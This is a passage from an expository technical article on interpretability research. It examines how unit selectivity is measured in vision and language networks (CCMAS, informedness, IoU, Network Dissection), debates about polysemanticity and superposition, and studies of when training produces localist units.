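The mean activation for non-butterfly images is only 1.6 because about 83 per cent of all images give an activation of exactly zero. The roughly 124,000 non-butterfly images that do activate the unit have a mean activation of about 9.5. CCMAS therefore depends heavily on how often a unit's activation is zero, and many units in these layers have zero activation for most images.

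The unit's maximum informedness for Monarchs is 0.82. Its activation is zero for 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images, so any useful threshold catches at most 1,169 of them, a recall of 0.94. Informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate, so the false-positive rate at the best threshold is at most 0.94 − 0.82 = 0.12. The table compares this threshold with two others.

| Threshold | Images above it | Monarchs above it | Recall | False-positive rate | Share above it that are not Monarchs | Informedness |
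| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 60 | 60 | 59 | 0.05 | about 0.000001 | 1.7% | 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | about 87,600 | 1,169 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 98.7% | 0.82 |
| Any activity at all | about 124,800 | 1,169 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 99.1% | 0.77 |

In the middle row, the unit stays below the threshold for 88 per cent of non-Monarch images, yet nearly all the images above the threshold are non-Monarchs. This is because Monarchs are rare, at one image in 581. The 12 per cent of the 720,295 non-Monarch images that exceed the threshold number about 86,400, far more than the 1,169 Monarchs that do.

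Even a much better unit, with a recall of 0.94 and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, would respond above the threshold to six non-butterflies for every butterfly. The numbers would be equal only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.16 per cent.

### Two meanings of "false alarm rate"

Gale and colleagues use the name "false-alarm rate" for two of the columns in that table. Their methods section defines it as the share of non-members that exceed the threshold, which is the false-positive rate. In their results, they report a rate of over 99 per cent for the butterfly unit at its best threshold, and they explain a similar figure for another Monarch unit as the share of images above the threshold that are not Monarchs. They add that no unit had a rate below 0.96. This must be the share of images above the threshold that are not members of the class, because a false-positive rate of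 0.96 would limit informedness to 0.04.

The figure of 99 per cent also seems slightly too high, though the difference matters little. The paper's counts give at most about 98.7 per cent at the threshold of maximum informedness, while 99 per cent fits the images that activate the unit at all.

Confusing the two quantities matters more, because a reader who relies on the definition in the methods will conclude that the butterfly unit responds to nearly every image without a butterfly, although it exceeds its threshold for at most about one in eight of them. Every class is rare in a set of 1,000 classes, so for any unit that is not excellent, one should expect 96 per cent or more of the images above the threshold to come from other classes. Maximum informedness raises this share further because it gives 1 per cent of the butterflies (12 images) the same weight as 1 per cent of the non-butterflies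 (7,203 images), and so picks a threshold far too low for finding a rare class.

So the minimum of 0.96 is weak evidence against object detectors, but the criticism of top-60 precision does not depend on it. A unit can score 0.98 on that measure while 95 per cent of the class lies below the cut-off, so the measure is a poor guide to whether the unit detects that class.

The conclusion that no unit is an object detector depends on the standard used. Gale and colleagues call the choice of standard a terminological matter, and suggest one that seems fair: at some threshold, the unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. For Monarchs, this means at least 621 butterflies above the threshold, and fewer non-butterflies than butterflies. The published scores do not show whether any unit meets this standard, because recall at perfect precision and the version that allows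 5 per cent of false alarms are both stricter, while the threshold of maximum informedness is too lax. Some unit might meet the standard at a threshold between these.

The output units give another reason for caution about the figure of 8 per cent. In the 2019 version, Gale and colleagues applied the same measures to AlexNet's output layer. The network classified every goldfinch picture in the data set correctly, yet its "goldfinch" output unit had a recall at perfect precision of only 8.4 per cent, which was among the highest in the layer.

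The explanation is that the network does not compare images with each other. For each image, it compares the 1,000 output units and picks the most active. A goldfinch picture needs to activate the goldfinch unit more than it activates the other output units, and it does not matter if a picture of some other bird activates the goldfinch unit more strongly still. The last step in the network, called softmax, makes this comparison explicit. It turns each output activation *z*ᵢ into a probability

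*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*₁₀₀₀)).

After this step, the goldfinch unit's recall at perfect precision was 95.2 per cent. The average over all output units rose from about 5 to about 80 per cent. (The paper is inconsistent about how many softmax units pass the strict localist test, giving 10 per cent in one place and none in another.)

A unit can therefore score 8 per cent and still be the one the network relies on to name a class. The goldfinch unit still differs from the butterfly unit, because almost all goldfinch pictures activate it more than most other pictures do, whereas the butterfly unit misses 72 Monarchs altogether.

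### Pictures that a unit prefers

Le and colleagues' paper is also an early example of a different approach, in which researchers generate an image that activates the unit strongly and look at it. This is activation maximization. If φ(*x*) is the unit's activation for image *x*, the aim is to find

*x*\* = argmax φ(*x*),

the image with the highest activation. One could start from noise and change each pixel in whatever direction increases φ, but the result usually still looks like noise to a person. Gale and colleagues therefore used a method that adjusts the input to a second network, which has learned to generate realistic pictures. The search takes 200 small steps, and rewards images for being realistic and diverse as well as for activating the unit.

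One of these pictures, made for a conv5 unit in AlexNet, looks like a lighthouse, which might suggest that the unit is a lighthouse detector. Gale and colleagues were the first to measure how often people can interpret such pictures. They generated 100 images for each of 3,299 units, showed them in panels to 333 volunteers, and asked whether the images in a panel had an object, animal or place in common. Five or six people saw each panel, and those who answered "yes" then named what the images had in common.

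| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Of those units, name fits the most active image | Of those units, name fits the class with the highest CCMAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

Fewer than 5 per cent of the hidden units produced pictures that people consistently saw as an object. For those units, the object people named often did not match the other measures. For example, everyone saw dogs in the pictures for conv5 unit 183. The photograph that activated it most was of a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but its highest CCMAS was for the class "monitor".

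The output row gives some idea of how much the method misses. Each output unit has a known class, but about 40 per cent did not produce consistently recognisable pictures. The unit for toy shops was one of these, perhaps because a toy shop has no particular shape. If the method misses hidden object detectors equally often, the true share would be about 7 per cent in conv5 and 5 per cent in fc6, which is still small. Volunteers also had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. So the study is good evidence that few of these units prefer recognisable objects, but it does not measure how many prefer only these simpler features.

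### Where the bus is

AlexNet was old by 2020, so Gale and colleagues also looked at two later architectures, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They tested the 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in three trained networks, rather than repeating the full analysis. The test used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which only 300 belonged to the three bus classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus). Two of the networks were trained on Places-365, a collection of scenes with labels such as "kitchen" and "forest", and had no "bus" class.

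The table shows the unit from each network that the paper highlights for its high IoU. Precision here is the share of bus images among the 100 images that activate the unit most.

| Network and training images | IoU | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images | CCMAS | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| GoogLeNet, Places-365 | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
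| VGG-16, Places-365 | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

On average, images of buses activate all three units more than other images do, but none of the 100 images that activated the first unit most was of a bus. The most precise of the 49 units had a precision of 0.58 and an IoU of only 0.08. Gale and colleagues conclude that Network Dissection gives a misleading picture of these units.

A reasonable defence of Network Dissection is that it measures where a concept appears in an image, not which class the image belongs to. An ImageNet photograph has only one label, so a street scene labelled "traffic light" may well contain a bus. If a unit is active on exactly the bus's pixels, Network Dissection counts this in the unit's favour, but the precision score counts it as an error. This defence is especially strong for networks trained on scenes, where a unit might signal a bus that isn't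 the subject of the photograph.

Base rates matter here too, but this time they make the units look more selective. Buses make up 0.3 per cent of the test images, so this VGG-16 unit's precision of 0.53 is about 177 times what chance would give, and it is very likely that the unit has something to do with buses.

But this defence does not justify the word "detector". Unlabelled buses in the background are unlikely to account for all 100 of the images that most activate the first GoogLeNet unit, so something else probably activates it more strongly than buses do. The IoU scores do not indicate a close match either. If the active and marked regions are equally large, an IoU of 0.17 means that 29 per cent of the active region lies on buses. Giving each channel only its top label also hides the other concepts that passed the cut-off. For example, a channel with an IoU of 0.05 for buses and 0.045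 for trains would be reported as a bus detector.

Gale and colleagues describe the butterfly unit as responding to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes. That description probably fits the bus units too. Identifying such features is a separate question from how to score them.

### Testing the measures

All of this suggests testing the measures before using them on units. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They treat each measure as a function of two lists, one of the unit's activation on each input and one of whether a proposed concept is present in each input.

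Their motivating example is a unit that responds to dogs and cats but to no other animals. The right label is "pet", because "dog" is too narrow and "animal" is too broad. A good measure should give "pet" the highest score, but a measure based only on the images that activate the unit scores "animal" just as high, because every pet is an animal. The butterfly unit has the same problem. At least 59 of its top 60 images show insects, so "insect" scores at least as high as "Monarch butterfly".

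Oikarinen and colleagues use two tests to check measures of how well a concept describes a unit. Both tests start with a unit and its correct concept. The missing labels test removes a random half of the concept's labels, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels to random inputs until twice as many inputs are labelled with the concept, to imitate a description that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90 per cent of the units, both in real image and language networks and in simulations of ideal units.

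The share of top images that show the concept, which is what Zhou and colleagues measured, failed the extra labels test completely: the score did not fall noticeably for a single unit. (Confusingly, Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure "recall", because they treat the unit's activity as the truth and the concept as a prediction of it.)

They also tested a measure equal to (informedness + 1) / 2. In the missing labels test, its score fell for only 64 per cent of real units, again because rare classes hardly affect the false-positive rate. For example, a unit might be fully on for all 1,241 Monarchs and for 1,241 Viceroys, the lookalike species, and off for everything else. As a Monarch detector it would have a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.0017, so its informedness would be 0.998, although half the butterflies it responds to are the wrong species. Its CCMAS would be 0.997.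 CCMAS was not among the 18 measures tested, but the plain difference between the two means was, and it also failed the missing labels test.

Only five measures passed both tests: IoU, F1, the correlation between activation and concept, cosine similarity, and the area under the curve of precision against recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

F1 = 2 × hits / (images above the threshold + members of the class).

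F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank labels in the same order. The unit that confuses Monarchs with Viceroys has an F1 of 0.67. The AlexNet butterfly unit has an F1 of 0.09 at the top-60 threshold, because it misses so many butterflies, and 0.03 at the threshold of maximum informedness, because it includes so many other images. Its F1 may be highest at a threshold between these two.

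Network Dissection therefore uses one of the measures that pass both tests, but this does not justify its cut-off. The tests check whether a score falls when the labels get worse, so a measure can pass them even if researchers call a channel a detector at a very low score. Oikarinen and colleagues themselves regard passing as necessary but not sufficient.

They also checked how well each measure identifies the correct label for units whose function is known, such as output units. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1, IoU and the rescaled informedness each scored 0.81, and the share of top images scored 0.67. This check therefore does not distinguish the rescaled informedness from IoU. They acknowledge that output units may differ from hidden ones.

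Measures of selectivity also disagree about faces. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four ways of identifying face-selective units in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. One was an index that, like CCMAS, compares mean responses, with a cut-off meant to select units that respond at least twice as strongly to faces as to other images. Another was *d*′, which divides the difference between the means by the spread of the responses. The other two were statistical tests. When they treated each position in a channel separately, the index selected up to 20 per cent of the positions as face-selective, while none of the other measures selected more than 3 per cent. When they treated each channel as a whole, *d*′ selected the most, up to 35 per cent.

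The proportion of "face units" in the same network can vary severalfold with the choice of measure. The four measures also differed in which channels they identified as selective. But when Lado and Dobs took equal numbers of channels chosen by each measure and trained a classifier on each set's activity to tell the faces of 100 people apart, all four sets did about equally well.

Researchers have also examined newer image networks, though often with different methods. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* reports that Network Dissection, with the same cut-off of 0.04, also finds object detectors in ResNet, a later and much deeper design than AlexNet. In 2023 Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed people the images that most activated a unit and asked whether a new image resembled them. They found that scale alone does not improve the interpretability of vision models.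 But this method depends on a unit's most activating images, and it is close to a measure that failed the extra labels test. In 2025 Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no study with human judges that had used a measure that passes both tests.

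## What does a unit detect if it responds to only a few classes?

A measure of selectivity can score a label only after somebody has proposed one. This is difficult for a unit that responds strongly to a handful of classes, say 3 out of 1,000. Suppose the three are zebras, tigers and bees. At least four readings fit:

| Reading | What the unit would signal here | A test that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
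| It detects one class badly | Zebras, with tigers and bees as false alarms | Compare all three classes at every level of activation; zebras should dominate the top |
| It detects a feature that the classes share | Stripes | Show it a striped shirt |
| It computes an either-or of related things | An animal with a zebra's mane, a tiger's face or a bee's wings | Show it a bee with its stripes painted over |
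| It serves several unrelated features | Long grass and flower petals | Show it a flower with no bee on it |

Class labels alone cannot separate these readings, because the same three classes come out on top in every case.

The number of classes a unit responds to also depends on how the data set divides them. In 2014 Agrawal, Girshick and Malik looked for grandmother cells among the 256 channels in the fifth layer of a network much like AlexNet, using a data set with only 20 classes. They found channels that came close for a few classes, such as people, bicycles, cars and cats. For most classes, a classifier needed the combined activity of many channels. ImageNet divides domestic cats into five classes (tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian), so a perfect cat detector would respond to five classes in ImageNet but only one in the 20-class data set.

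### What a response tells an observer

If 1,000 classes are equally common, naming the right one takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, or about ten yes-or-no questions. Once a unit that responds to every member of three classes and to nothing else is on, only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits remain. Its response therefore provides

log₂(1,000 / 3) ≈ 8.4 bits.

When the unit is on, it provides a lot of information for a single unit, and a second unit could supply the rest if it were on for only one of the three classes. But the first unit is on for only 3 images in 1,000, and when it is off, it rules out almost nothing. Averaged over all images, it provides about 0.03 bits.

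The figure of 8.4 bits also requires the unit to be almost perfectly reliable. If the unit responds to even 1 per cent of the images in the other 997 classes, those images account for more than three quarters of its responses, and a response provides only about 1.2 bits. The Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet is much less reliable than that.

An observer can use the unit to narrow down an input's class without knowing whether the unit responds to stripes or to grass. Page's researcher could use the great-aunt cell in the same way to tell a grandmother from a wrestler.

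### Curve detectors

The most thorough attempt to establish what a unit detects concerns a family of units in InceptionV1, the network also known as GoogLeNet. *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, makes four claims about these units:

- They respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to accompany curves.
- They respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
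- They have no meaningful second function.
- Between them they cover every orientation.

Curves occur in photographs of almost every class, so units that detect curves would score as unselective on a measure based on classes. But the methods used to study them work just as well for a unit that responds to three classes.

One method is to examine images from across a unit's whole range of activation. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, taking them from every level of activation. When a unit was strongly active, the patch reliably contained a curve in roughly the right orientation. Weaker activity often came from straight edges and angles. A unit's top 60 images would not show a second function that appears only at moderate activation, but this kind of sorting should reveal it unless it is rare.

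A curve unit can respond weakly to edges and angles and still be a curve detector, depending on how it computes its response. Suppose five units in an earlier layer respond to short lines at successive points along an arc. Each adds 2 to the curve unit's sum when it is active, and the constant is −5. A full curve activates all five and gives 10 − 5 = 5. A straight edge that matches three of them gives 6 − 5 = 1. In this example, the weak response to the edge is a by-product of detecting curves, and the article interprets the real units in the same way.

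Controlled stimuli help test what causes a unit to respond. Curves in photographs appear with other things, such as wheels, faces and shadows, but a researcher can draw a curve on a plain background and change only its radius or orientation. Plotting a unit's activation against such a property gives a tuning curve, a standard tool in neuroscience. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes another family of units, which respond when one side of an image patch has fine texture and the other side is smooth. In photographs, these units often respond at the edges of objects, but they also respond to a change in texture where no object ends, so "edge-of-object detector" would be the wrong label.

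A unit's weights are also evidence of what it detects. A curve unit receives positive weights from earlier units that respond to lines and simple curves lying along its arc, and negative weights from units that prefer conflicting orientations. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes this arrangement and an artificial version of it, whose weights the researchers set by hand. The handmade units responded approximately as the trained ones do across a range of radii and orientations. This result would be hard to get if the researchers were wrong about what the units compute.

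Later layers combine the curve units into units for circles, spirals and more complex shapes, which is consistent with the curve units detecting curves.

A researcher would have to repeat all of this for each new family of units. Curves are also a favourable case, because anyone can draw one and vary it along two or three obvious dimensions. A tuning curve for "maypole" would be harder to produce.

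### Several routes to the same unit

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, give a clear example of an either-or. InceptionV1 has separate units for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right, and the two kinds inhibit each other. Units in a later layer receive positive weights from both. If *L* and *R* are the activations of the left and right units, such a unit computes something like

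*a* = *f*(*L* + *R*),

which is high if either is high. The unit responds to dog heads in both directions, but the two views take different routes to it.

The weights can therefore show whether a unit detects a shared feature or responds to either of two things. A stripe detector would receive the same signal for zebras and tigers, whereas an either-or unit would receive different signals from different earlier units. The weights don't show whether the two things are related, because the sum has the same form if *L* stands for a cat and *R* for a car.

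Logical descriptions have the same limitation. Network Dissection gives each unit one concept, and in 2020 Mu and Andreas extended it to search for combinations of concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not". The search starts from the single concepts that best match a unit's active regions, adds one concept at a time and keeps the best candidates. For a network trained to recognise scenes, it produced descriptions such as "(water or river) and not blue". The average intersection over union rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten.

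An increase is unsurprising, since a search that may use ten concepts can still choose the best single one. The score of 0.099 is also still low. If a unit's active region and the described region are the same size, only about 18 per cent of each overlaps the other.

Mu and Andreas examined 128 unit descriptions, each with three concepts, and judged that 69 per cent combined the concepts meaningfully. The other 31 per cent looked polysemantic. The formula "A or B or C" looks the same in both groups, so they had to decide whether A, B and C belonged together.

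Some units respond to classes that are related but look nothing alike. In 2021 Goh and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. One unit on the image side responds to photographs of spiders, people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and pictures of the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared such units with the Halle Berry cell, which also responded to a face, a costume and a written name. A spider and the letters of its name share no outline or texture, so the unit must recognize them by more than one route. Grouping these images is useful to the model because their captions are all likely to contain the word "spider".

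Another CLIP unit responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. When Goh and colleagues laid strings of dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, the model classified the photograph as a piggy bank. At least in this case, the unit signalled something like "money" to the later stages, whether a piggy bank or dollar signs had activated it.

One unit responds most strongly to images of Donald Trump, including photographs in many settings and caricatures. It also responds to his political slogans and, weakly, to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, much as the Jennifer Aniston cell responded to Lisa Kudrow. By themselves, these responses could come from a unit for Trump that gives a false alarm for Pence, or from a unit for Trump's political circle, of which Pence is a genuine but weak instance.

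### Cats and cars

The best-known example of a polysemantic unit is also in *Zoom In*. The unit is in a late layer of InceptionV1 and responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues generated images that activate it strongly, and these showed the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the unit detects each of these separately, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share. AISafety.info later repeated this view for a general audience, saying that as far as anyone could tell, the unit just happened to respond to unrelated features.

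Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cars and receives signals from earlier units that detect windows, car bodies and wheels, with the windows at the top and the wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over several units that respond mainly to dogs. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, has since changed his mind. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he describes returning to the grid of cat and car images, which he had seen hundreds of times. This time he spent a few seconds wondering what one thing it might show, and decided that the unit responds to V shapes (quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*).

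Other pictures support his claim. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces activate the unit, while rounded shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables also activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

The flames and pool tables are the best evidence, because nobody would have predicted them from the label "cat or car". The dobermann is useful too, since a unit for animal faces in general should respond to it. But a V shape does not obviously explain the whiskers and furry legs in the generated images. Perhaps the unit has some weights for a pointed outline and others for fur or chrome, so both accounts are partly right. Testing the unit on drawn Vs at many angles, without fur or metal, would show how much of the response the outline alone can produce.

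Cammarata also reports more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that each detect one pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If that is correct, some of the dog units that receive a signal for cars may be responding to a shared pose.

His other main result concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable units. After later improvements to the network's design, with the same model size and training data, he finds that 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer are easy to interpret. This counts against the idea that a shortage of units forced the network to mix unrelated things, because the shortage should have stayed about the same. But the result depends on how generously one counts a unit as interpretable.

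A unit can respond to two unrelated features even when the network has enough units to give each feature its own. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways for a unit to be polysemantic without superposition, and the simplest involves features that don't line up with the units. Suppose feature A raises the activity of two units by 1 each, while feature B raises the first unit by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The first unit responds to both features. But there are as many units as features, and half the sum of the two activities is exactly the strength of A, while half the difference (first minus second) is exactly the strength of B.

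### Who decides what is related?

*Zoom In* described the cat and car unit as serving unrelated features, but six years later one of its authors thought the same unit detected a single shape. This suggests that features sometimes seem unrelated only because the observer lacks a concept that covers them both. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* makes the point with the English word "gate". To someone whose language has separate words for gates for people and gates for vehicles, "gate" would seem to have two meanings, although English speakers hear only one.

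Cammarata similarly concludes that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". One neuron in a language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text, so he thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words, and a translation of the Bengali also suggested a connection to "pr".

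He explains many of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a developing neuron branches out from one pattern to related ones. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. Each step is reasonable, but an observer who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call them unrelated. This case fits none of the four readings neatly. It is closest to an either-or, except that each item is related to its neighbour but not to all the others.

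A patient observer can find a connection between any two things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions units in image networks that respond to "poetry" and "dice". Poetry and dice both have small dark marks on a pale background, but so do barcodes and dalmatians. A connection proposed after seeing the images is only a hypothesis, which gains support if it predicts the response to new images, as the V shape did with flames. It would also help to know how often people find a connection where none exists, for example among images that activate a random mixture of units. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, includes random directions as a baseline.

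They also describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. It is unclear whether the neuron detects one thing or two, because tornadoes occur in Colorado but also in many other places.

The answers to such questions affect estimates of how many neurons have a single meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's essay uses too loose a definition of a single-meaning neuron and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

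The comparison with earlier work has a similar problem, because the old and new figures appear to come from different tests. Hindustan Times compares the 1.7 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, that Cammarata could interpret in 2023 with the roughly 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 that he now finds to have one main meaning. The old figure appears to be the share of neurons (5,203 out of about 307,000) for which a short automatic description accounted for more than half the variation in activity. Having one main meaning is a much easier test to pass. thezvi also warns that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like.

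### Words with two meanings

Researchers can measure part of this problem using words with several meanings. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about both lenders and rivers might detect two unrelated features, or it might respond only to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to distinguish these possibilities.

They took 407 words, each with two clearly different meanings, from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. They then compared the activity of a model's neurons at the word in question for four kinds of sentence pair:

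| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same word | "bank" (river) and "bank" (river) | "bank" (river) and "bank" (lender) |
| Different word | "bank" (river) and "shore" | "bank" (river) and "kick" |

In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activity was more similar for the same word with different meanings (a river "bank" and a financial "bank") than for different words with the same meaning ("bank" and "shore"). If neurons mainly followed meaning, the opposite would be true. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for different words.

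Ait Hou and Hwa divide this gap by the difference between the most similar kind of pair (same word, same meaning) and the least similar (different word, different meaning). Suppose a shared word adds *W* to the similarity and a shared meaning adds *M*, independently of each other, which their checks support. The ratio is then

*R* = (*W* − *M*) / (*W* + *M*).

In GPT-2, *R* falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. A shared word therefore adds between six and seven times as much similarity as a shared meaning in the first layer, and 1.8 times as much in the last. The true ratios may be somewhat lower, because few synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and any difference in meaning reduces the measured value of *M*.

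Researchers looked for neurons that respond to a particular word consistently and more than to other words, without using the labels for meaning. Of these neurons in GPT-2, 67.3 per cent responded almost equally to the word's two meanings, and only 0.1 per cent distinguished them sharply. When a neuron responds almost equally to both meanings, the shared feature is the word's spelling, and the neuron looks polysemantic only if the sentences are sorted by meaning.

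Most neurons that appear polysemantic have so far kept that label after a correction for word form. Ait Hou and Hwa flagged neurons using a standard score and found that about 57 per cent of the sentence pairs that activated them shared a word. The share must be lower in ordinary text, because every sentence in their data contained an ambiguous word. When they corrected the score for word form, only 6.5 per cent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2's middle layer lost the label, and 10.4 per cent on average across layers. They call this a conservative estimate, since the correction covers only the 50 strongest neurons for each word.

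One of Ait Hou and Hwa's examples doesn't fit their explanation. They describe a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned directions. This direction is active for 47.5 per cent of all inputs and responds about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". They conclude that it encodes word form, but a direction that responds to so many words can't be detecting the form of any one of them. We would expect a word detector to respond equally to both meanings of a word, but we would expect the same of any direction that is active for about half of all inputs.

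### What a unit adds to the output

A mixture of inputs that looks arbitrary can make sense once we consider which outputs the units affect. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that often influence the same predictions, then switched each group off. One group of 42 neurons matters when the model completes "2\*8=", factorises 799 and converts 112 kilometres into miles. The model has to multiply or divide in all three cases, though the texts might seem unrelated if sorted by subject.

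Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, apply the same idea to single neurons. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, contributes to the answer both when the question is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatically generated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention the name.

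Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out polysemanticity, because a neuron could still add one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others, for example one when its activity is positive and the other when it is negative.

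## When does training produce localist units?

If a hidden unit learns to represent a single thing, the cause must lie in the task, the data or the network's design. Bowers and his colleagues first studied short-term memory, because holding several things in memory at once risks the superposition catastrophe, in which the patterns representing them blend.

### Holding several words at once

Suppose a memory codes three-letter words by switching on one unit for the first letter, one for the vowel and one for the last letter. BAN on its own is unambiguous. But if BAN and COP are active together, the units for B, C, A, O, N and P are all on, and the same six units would be on for BAP and CON, for BON and CAP, or for BOP and CAN. With *k* words that have no letters in common, the number of possible readings is

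(*k*!)²,

which is 4 for two words, 36 for three and 518,400 for six. The press release University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014) illustrates the localist remedy with separate units for RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY, which can all be on together without ambiguity.

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers and three colleagues tested whether training would produce localist units. They used a recurrent network, whose hidden layer receives its own previous activity along with each new input, so it can retain earlier inputs. When they trained it on one word at a time, each hidden unit responded to many words. But when the network had to hold several words at once, in any order, some units came to respond to a single word or letter. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017)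 shows one of the 200 hidden units, which responded selectively to "cot".

A second set of experiments tested a rival explanation of how such networks resolve ambiguous blends. In 2006 Botvinick and Plaut had built a recurrent network that recalled lists of letters in order, apparently with distributed patterns. They thought it resolved blends by favouring the lists that were most likely given its training. Such a bias should make unfamiliar items hard to recall, yet people easily repeat a pair of invented words such as "blip, blap". A later version of the network that had learned about 25 letters usually failed on a new letter, but another that had learned 999 of 1,000 syllables could recall the remaining one.

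Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, suspected that vocabulary size made the difference. They built 1,000 words from ten opening consonants, ten vowels or vowel pairs, and ten final consonants, all of which they call letters. They trained networks with 200 hidden units to recall lists of up to nine words in order, drawn from a vocabulary of either 30 or 300. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on one word at a time.

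After training, they recorded every hidden unit's response to all 1,000 words. For each unit and letter, they measured the gap as the lowest activation for words with that letter minus the highest for words without it. A positive gap means the unit passes the strict localist test for the letter. They counted units with a gap of more than 0.1 (the largest possible gap is 1) and repeated all the training five times.

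| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Selective letter units, out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | none |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | none |
| Lists | 30 | very poor | none |
| Lists | 300 | excellent | 24 on average |

In one network from the bottom row, a unit had an activation near 1 for every word containing "k" and near 0 for every other word. Altogether 33 units in that network were selective, and they covered 23 of the 30 letters. (Four of the 33 worked in reverse and switched off for their letter.)

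Holding several words at once was not enough to produce localist units, since training on lists from the small vocabulary didn't produce any. Bowers and colleagues suggest that a network with only 30 words can rely on guessing that a blend consists of familiar words, but with 300 words, too many familiar combinations fit the same blend.

A rough calculation supports this. A word chosen at random has a 3 per cent chance of being in the small vocabulary and a 30 per cent chance of being in the large one. When BAN and COP are active together, the expected number of other pairs in which both words are familiar is 3 × 0.03² ≈ 0.003 with the small vocabulary and 3 × 0.3² = 0.27 with the large one. For six words with no letters in common, the expected number of alternative readings is about 0.06 with the small vocabulary and about 570 with the large one, so guessing familiar words nearly always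 gives the right answer with the small vocabulary but is almost useless with the large one.

But letter units don't fully solve the problem either. In the example with BAN and COP, every letter has its own unit, and the blend is still ambiguous. The network must also store which letters belong together and in what order. It may do this through how strongly each unit is active, but we can't tell from recordings of single words. The word units in the 2014 network don't have this ambiguity.

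The table is also relevant to the common belief that networks need distributed codes to generalise. The networks that learned one word at a time had distributed codes and handled new words well, but only the networks with localist letter units could recall whole lists of new words. Bowers and colleagues predicted that the earlier networks that had coped with new items would have localist units and that those that had failed would have distributed codes. Their analysis confirmed this.

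### Many inputs, one class

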